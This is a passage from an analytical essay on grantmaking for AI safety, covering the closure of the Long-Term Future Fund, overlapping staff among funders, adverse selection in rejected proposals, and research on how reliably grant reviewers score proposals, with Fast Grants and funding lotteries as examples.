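By the summer of 2026, the LTFF's managers no longer wanted to run it. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* argues that making small grants requires people with dedicated time, especially to coordinate with operations staff, but that full-time grantmaking isn't a good way to develop deep views about the field. The LTFF had chosen people with deep views, accepting that they would have little time. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, is hiring a full-time grantmaker to work with its head, Lowe Lundin.

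Full-time staff should be able to answer applicants more reliably, although Lundin was already leading AI grantmaking at another funder, the Astralis Foundation. The new fund hasn't promised a response time yet, but it plans to publish one in its quarterly reports, which will make it easier to judge than the LTFF was.

### The same people at several funders

An intermediary is less useful as a second opinion if its staff think like its main funder. In 2022, Open Philanthropy funded the entire operating budget of EA Funds and 40% to 45% of the LTFF's costs (the fund's reports differ). Zabel supervised Bergal at Open Philanthropy, sat on the board of the charity that hosted EA Funds, and regularly advised Parikh.

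Parikh and Open Philanthropy both wanted to separate the two organizations further. From August 2023, they planned to have separate people in charge, and Parikh began meeting with a different board member. He hoped this would make applicants more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy still funded EA Funds, however. At some point after May 2023, it recommended two more grants to EA Funds, totaling just over $5 million, for operating costs and regranting.

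Open Philanthropy designed the matching offer to give more weight to other donors' opinions of the fund. Zabel warned people not to read it as a strong endorsement. Some donors probably read it that way anyway, since a large funder's offer to triple a gift looks like approval. If donors trust a fund because of the match, and the funder matches whatever donors give, the fund can receive a lot of money without either of them evaluating it again.

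Independent funders can also share reviewers. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* notes that Habryka has helped distribute more than $150 million through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the LTFF, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and Lightspeed Grants. He also started Lightcone Commons. His colleagues at these funders often disagree with him, but someone who applies to three of them may get fewer than three independent opinions.

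Rebecca Kagan, a former LTFF manager, wrote that the fund's managers relied on their own networks and on other people's impressions, so applicants they already knew were much more likely to get money. She thought the fund should hire people with more time and less expertise, because someone with 20 hours can interview a stranger and call former colleagues, while an expert with two hours will usually ask a friend.

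The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) had a rule of leaning towards making a grant if one manager was very excited and the others were neutral, which made it less dependent on consensus. A $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, which runs websites for people interested in AI safety, passed a vote although two of the managers who had studied it doubted that it met the fund's bar. The rule helps unusual projects only if the managers form their own opinions before they talk to each other.

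Intermediaries can also fund other intermediaries. Giving What We Can (2023) evaluated Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, looking at some of the private reasoning behind its grants, and planned to give that fund half the budget of its own Risks and Resilience Fund. A donation could then pass through two funds before reaching a project. One evaluation can help many small donors decide where to give, but people who can evaluate a fund could often evaluate grants instead.

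Each intermediary can also take a share of the money. Lightcone Commons normally charges 3% for its platform and 2% for evaluators, though it waived both fees for the LTFF's remaining money. On a first round of $15 million to $25 million, full fees would total $750,000 to $1.25 million. Whether that is worth paying depends on how often the evaluators find good projects that funders would have missed, rather than recommending organizations the funders already know.

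### Projects that another funder turned down

New funders face what economists call adverse selection, because experienced funders have already backed many of the good projects, and some of the rest have problems that a newcomer doesn't know about.

Suppose that half of 100 proposals are good, and that the first funder approves 80% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. It rejects 45, of which only 10 are good. If those 45 go to a second funder that is equally accurate but doesn't know they were rejected, it will approve about 8 good projects and 10 or 11 bad ones. More than half of its grants will be mistakes, even though its staff are as skilled as the first funder's.

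The LTFF's Zhang gives anonymized examples in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023). One academic proposed what sounded like a new line of research, but a scientist in a neighbouring field told Zhang it was already common. Other applicants had produced nothing with an earlier grant. Another grantmaker described serious doubts about one project leader's competence in a sensitive field. There was also credible evidence that some applicants had faked data or plagiarized.

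Several donors told an LTFF manager that they had funded a project because they were sure the LTFF would fund it and they could do so faster. The manager found that the fund had already rejected some of these projects and would probably have rejected others.

Zhang also describes a case where caution would have been a mistake. Some details of an applicant's history worried Zhang, but before Zhang finished investigating, another grantmaker funded the project, apparently without checking the same things. None of the worries seem to have come true.

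Funders often can't publish their reasons for rejecting someone. The information may be private, writing it up takes time, and public criticism could damage an applicant's career, lead other funders to copy a doubtful decision, or make people reluctant to apply. A private conversation between funders avoids some of these problems, but Zhang says other funders often don't think to ask.

A shortage of staff makes rejections harder to interpret. Suppose that, besides the 45 proposals the first funder rejected on their merits, it turned away another 45 unread, half of them good. About 36% of the 90 unfunded proposals would be good, compared with 22% of those rejected on their merits. A second funder who knew which proposals had gone unread could concentrate on those. The LTFF's pause in 2023 also left some projects unfunded that its managers had read and liked, and these needed money more than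 vetting.

Funders could help each other a great deal by disclosing, with the applicant's permission, whether they rejected an application on its merits, ran out of money or never properly reviewed it. This would reveal little private information and take almost no time.

A commenter from Manifund doubted that the organization should focus much on adverse selection. They compared early grants to startup investments, where one huge success can pay for 99 failures. If one project in 100 is worth 1,000 units, four do 100 units of harm each, and the rest have no effect, funding all of them still gains 600 units. But if two are worth 1,000 units each and three do 1,000 units of harm each, funding all of them loses 1,000.

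The commenter thought that the best projects do much more good than the worst do harm, and that many of the best don't look promising at first. Another commenter replied that an investor can lose only the money invested, while a bad grant can do much more damage than that. Like the unilateralist's curse, this risk matters more for a political campaign than for a few months of theoretical research.

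## Studies of grant review in science and other philanthropy

The earlier worked examples used an invented reviewer who approved 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. Science funders receive enough applications to measure how accurate real reviewers are, and a single reviewer seems to be less accurate than the invented one. Their data give a rough idea of how much a funder gains from more hours of reading. The data don't cover the value of phoning a founder's former colleagues, because scientific reviewers mostly judge written proposals.

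### What a second reader adds

*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders between 2013 and 2024, and its main analysis uses 89,284 of the reviews. The lead author works at one of the funders, the Foundation Dam. The reliability of a single reviewer's score, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications, ranged from 0.18 to 0.29.

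The funders averaged three to five reviews per application, which raised reliability to 0.50 to 0.65. They would have needed 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability.

If one reviewer's reliability is *r*, the average score of *k* independent reviewers has a reliability of

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

The table uses *r* = 0.23, the figure for the Research Council of Norway, which supplied most of the data. The last two columns also depend on the assumptions that quality and scores follow a bell curve, that the funder approves every proposal that scores above average, and that a proposal's true quality is the average rating a very large group of reviewers would give it.

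| Reviewers | Reliability | Better half of proposals approved | Worse half approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 66% | 34% |
| 2 | 0.37 | 71% | 29% |
| 3 | 0.47 | 74% | 26% |
| 4 | 0.54 | 76% | 24% |
| 11 | 0.77 | 84% | 16% |

Matching the invented reviewer takes about four real ones. Adding a second reviewer raises reliability by 0.14, and adding an eleventh raises it by less than 0.02.

The value of a second reviewer depends on the funding bar. Suppose a funder has time for 100 reviews and enough money for every proposal it expects to clear its bar. If the bar is at the average quality of proposals, reading 100 proposals once gains about 57% more value above the bar than reading 50 twice. But if only about one proposal in six deserves funding, reading 50 twice gains about twice as much as reading 100 once, because one favourable review is seldom enough to justify a grant. So the earlier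 argument for reading new proposals before rereading old ones fails when the bar is high. This supports the forum user's point in 2019 that higher standards require more vetting.

More effort per review seems to help slightly. Hesselberg and colleagues found about 6% less disagreement among reviewers who had to assess an application in depth, but about 15% more among outside experts chosen for their knowledge of the subject. The funders didn't assign reviewers at random and may have sent experts the hardest applications, and experts may disagree about real problems that others don't notice. But the result gives mild support to Kagan's suggestion that the Long-Term Future Fund should hire people with more time and less expertise. It also makes recruiting strong forecasters, as Peter Slattery suggested in a comment on Muehlhauser's appeal, look more reasonable.

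Disagreement among reviewers did not vary measurably with the size of the request. A funder that moves to larger grants therefore shouldn't expect its reviewers to agree more often, though each mistake will cost more.

Funders also shouldn't aim for as much agreement as possible, since two reviewers who think alike will often agree and miss the same things. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) find in *Choose Your Moments* that funding by average score puts novel ideas at a disadvantage. The S-process partly avoids this problem because a proposal needs only one enthusiastic recommender.

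### Telling good proposals from very good ones

The best-known evidence against grant review comes from *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018). In this experiment, 43 reviewers assessed 25 real applications using a copy of the review process at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which spends around $50 billion a year on health research. The estimated reliability of their scores was zero, and the data were consistent with anything up to 0.14. Even when reviewers listed the same number of strengths and weaknesses, they gave different scores.

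However, NIH had funded all 25 applications, one batch immediately and the other after revision (Hamilton, 2018, *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*). *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) shows why a sample of only funded applications is misleading.

Suppose real differences between proposals contribute 23 units of variation to the scores and everything else contributes 77, which gives a reliability of 0.23. If a researcher keeps only the best proposals, the contribution from real differences might shrink to 4 units. Reliability then falls to 4/81, or about 0.05, even though the reviewers are as good as before. With only a few reviews per proposal, the estimated reliability can easily be zero.

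Erosheva and colleagues measured how closely reviewers agreed on 72 applications to a biomedical programme and 2,076 to NIH. Inter-rater reliability was above 0.6 across the full range of application quality, but zero was a plausible estimate when they looked only at the top proposals.

*How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) describes a larger experiment in which 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH proposals, with about 26 reviews per proposal. It estimates that three reviewers give a reliability of 0.2 and that 12 would be needed for 0.5. NIH had initially rejected half of the proposals, so they varied more in quality than those in Pier's experiment. But NIH later funded revised versions of all the rejected proposals, so the sample still had few really poor ones.

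The reviewers in that experiment didn't meet, whereas NIH panels discuss the applications. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports that agreement between individual reviewers before discussion was 0.08 on a scale where 1 is perfect. After discussion, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was slightly below zero, so a different panel would have reached a different consensus. This experiment also used funded applications, so it probably exaggerates the disagreement. Still, grantmakers' confidence after a long meeting may come more from hearing their colleagues' opinions than from learning about the project.

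Reviewers are better at spotting weak proposals than at identifying strong ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81% to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones. In a separate test at the US National Science Foundation, new reviewers assessed 75 proposals that had won funding and 75 that hadn't, and a quarter of the decisions changed, compared with about half if the new decisions had been random.

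*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015) found high agreement among the experts who assessed applications to a European Union programme for researchers. Usually three experts assessed each proposal, and their agreement was high both before and after they met.

The evidence suggests that reviewers can reject many of the weakest proposals after a short first reading, but may not be able to tell which of the good ones is best even after several more hours. An AI safety funder with plenty of money has less need than NIH to rank the good proposals, since it can fund them all. It needs to know which proposals clear its bar, which is difficult if the bar falls among the good ones.

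### What review scores predict

Reviewers might agree and still be wrong, so some researchers have compared scores with what the funded projects later produced. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, followed more than 130,000 research grants that NIH funded from 1980 to 2008. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations. Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research* reports that a score 10 points worse also made a grant 19% less likely to lead to a high-impact publication and 14% less likely to lead to a patent. The link remained after Li and Agha controlled for applicants' publications, past grants and institutions, so reviewers probably learned something from the proposals that they couldn't have learned from a CV.

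Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants in the same data that scored in the best 20 percentiles, because NIH now seldom funds applications with worse scores. Within this group, scores explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. If NIH had funded only the better-scoring half of these grants, a grant in the top half for citations would have had a 58% chance of being chosen, compared with 50% in a random draw. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

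The two papers are compatible because results vary so much that scores can be bad at predicting what any one grant will achieve and still improve the average over thousands of grants. Fang and colleagues also found that each percentile point of worse score went with about 9.6 fewer citations, or 96 fewer for ten points, which is a large difference when half the grants had fewer than 128 citations. Some of the difference may be spurious, though. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while NIH became more selective, so newer grants tended to have both better scores and more citations.

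Neither paper measures how well reviewers judged the proposals they rejected, because those proposals had no NIH-funded results to count. Looking only at funded projects can also hide what reviewers got right. For example, if a funder backs projects that have either an excellent plan or an excellent team, grantees with mediocre plans will mostly have excellent teams. The quality of the plan will then seem to matter little, even though the rejected applicants, who had neither, might have done terribly.

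About 13% of NIH's main research grants in fiscal years 2003 to 2007 went to proposals that scored worse than the usual cutoff. NIH staff presumably had reasons for choosing these proposals, so the results of the funded work are a poor guide to what other proposals with similar scores would have achieved.

AI safety funders have the same difficulty. The later success of MATS or Timaeus doesn't show how many equally promising groups a funder turned away, and a high success rate among grantees could result from good judgement or excessive caution.

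### The speed of Fast Grants

Fast Grants is the clearest example of a philanthropic programme that deliberately cut review time. The economist Tyler Cowen, Stripe's Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu started it in 2020 to fund COVID-19 research. Research Money's *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results* describes an application that took 30 minutes or less and a promise to decide within 48 hours. The founders allowed more time in a later round, with money going out within two weeks.

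The founders expected a few hundred applications at most. According to RealKM (2021), they received 4,000 serious ones within a week and almost no spam. Over 2020 the programme raised more than $50 million and made more than 260 grants, or roughly $190,000 per grant. At the NIH, 10 to 20 scientists and officials typically appraise a proposal that wins funding.

The founders later surveyed recipients. Cowen reports in *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (Marginal Revolution, 2021) that 64% said the work wouldn't have happened without the grant and 32% said the grant sped it up by a few months. One grant funded Yale's SalivaDirect test, which couldn't get money in time from the university's own School of Public Health.

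Only 81 recipients answered the survey, and they had reasons to speak well of a programme that had funded them. Surveying rejected applicants would have helped to check the 64% figure. If most of them had done the work anyway with other money, the recipients were probably underestimating their alternatives. The survey also didn't compare the grants with ones that reviewers had examined for longer, so it can't show how much accuracy the founders gave up for speed.

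Fast Grants could move quickly partly because other institutions had already done much of the vetting. Applicants had to be heads of research groups already working on COVID-19, so they had university jobs, published papers and existing laboratories. A similar scheme could work for an AI safety funder's renewals and for established academics. Using it for unknown founders would be much riskier, because they may have no employer or published work for a reviewer to rely on.

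The absence of spam is also harder to repeat now that applicants can use AI, so a very short form may save applicants a lot of time but give staff more to check. Applicants' time matters too, since more than half of the surveyed recipients spent over a quarter of their working hours on grant applications.

### Drawing lots

If reviewers can't tell which good proposals are best, a funder could reject the weak ones and draw lots among the rest. Fang and colleagues suggest that NIH might save reviewers' time by identifying the top 20% of proposals, then funding within that group at random or according to its own priorities. *Research Funding* makes the full case for such a "modified lottery". The Health Research Council of New Zealand had already begun selecting some Explorer Grants by lot.

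The case for a lottery rests mainly on how poorly review scores predict results, along with simulations that Forscher and colleagues cite, and not on a comparison of projects chosen by lot with projects chosen by a panel. In Fang and colleagues' figures, however, grants in the best two percentiles earned significantly more citations than those with poorer scores. A lottery that treated the whole top 20% alike would lose that information.

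A forum user called VeryJerry similarly suggested that Coefficient Giving could set a bar and "pick randomly from everyone above it". But a funder with enough money for everyone above the bar doesn't need to choose between them. Its staff spend their time finding out who is above the bar, and a random draw afterwards wouldn't reduce that work.

A lottery would suit the grantmaking.ai round better, since reviewers there endorsed 91 projects but had money for only 33. Choosing the 33 at random would have saved the time spent deciding among the 91, and the 58 unfunded projects would have been a fair comparison group. Researchers could then have followed both groups to estimate what the grants achieved, which is impossible with Li and Agha's data.

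A funder short of staff could instead choose by lottery which plausible proposals to investigate fully. That would give strangers the same chance as people the grantmaker already knows. But it would ignore whatever the grantmaker could tell from a first reading, so it makes sense only after a quick screen.

### Outside reviewers for AI safety

Abramovitch estimated that there are 28 workers per grantmaker. In response, David T, the commenter who suggested part-time external reviewers, said he thought this was low compared with many other fields. In space technology, for example, funders have to evaluate and monitor 75-page applications that require specialist knowledge. Some government subsidy programmes fund fewer than 5% of their applicants and also have painful audit requirements. They cope partly by asking outsiders to do some of the evaluation.

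AI safety probably has enough people for this in total. Sending each of the 581 applications from the grantmaking.ai round to three reviewers would mean 1,743 reviews, or nearly 3,500 hours at two hours per review. If one in ten of the 1,400 workers in Abramovitch's figure were suitable, those 140 people would each do about 12 reviews, taking about 25 hours. That's manageable for one small round, but other funders would want the same people.

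Independence is harder to find, as David T expected. A reviewer at a research nonprofit may be competing for the same money, and one at an AI company may have to judge a project that criticizes the company. Forscher and colleagues were able to use fictitious names on proposals, but in a small field an expert can often guess who wrote a proposal. Hiding the names would also remove information that a funder needs, because a project's success depends heavily on whether the applicants can do the work.

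Outside reviewers also take up staff time. Staff have to find them, check for conflicts of interest, chase late reviews and decide what to do when reviewers disagree, which will probably be often, judging by the Norwegian figures. If the reviewers are the senior researchers whom Kulveit described in 2019, outside review only moves the shortage from staff to those researchers.

Outsiders are most useful for narrow questions, such as whether a line of research is new. For example, one scientist told Zhang that an academic's idea was already common. An answer like that takes an expert minutes and could save a grantmaker days. The expert doesn't need to know the applicant or the funder's strategy, or even work on AI safety. Outsiders are much less able to judge whether a field needs another organization, or whether two founders will still be working together in a year.

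### Judging new organizations

In Forscher and colleagues' experiment, reviewers agreed most about the lead researcher. They agreed much less about whether the research was important, and it would have taken at least 17 reviewers to rate importance with a reliability of 0.5. Forscher and colleagues speculate that reviewers judged the lead researcher simply by counting past grants and publications. Reviewers who do this will agree even if the count is a poor guide to the next project, and people who already have grants will keep getting them.

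A new AI safety organization has little measurable track record, so its reviewers will probably agree less than NIH's did, or will rely on a substitute such as a famous university or a friend's endorsement. Rereading the proposal won't help much. Calling references, setting a small piece of work or paying for a short trial might, but the studies of scientific review didn't measure any of these. The studies therefore give little reason to spend less time finding out about the people involved, and better reason to cut repeated readings of the same proposal by colleagues who haven't spoken to the applicant.

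Reviewers' ability to recognize weak proposals also only partly protects against harmful grants, because a harmful project can have competent leaders and a clear plan. Reviewers have to assess harm separately, and a lottery among technically sound proposals would not screen out such projects.

AI safety funders can't yet repeat Li and Agha's study of 130,000 grants. Even Coefficient Giving's technical team would need centuries to make that many at its 2025 rate. Funders also have no measure like citations that would work for a campaign, a fellowship and a research laboratory alike. A published paper may have no effect on how companies build AI, and a policy success may have to stay private.

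This kind of research is easier in AI safety in one respect, because several funders often see the same applicant. Some projects that one funder rejects get money from another, so their results become visible. These aren't a random sample of rejected projects, since another funder chose them. But a funder that had recorded its reasons and a score at the time could still check how often it had rejected projects that went on to do well, and whether its grantmakers had spent 40 hours or two on them.
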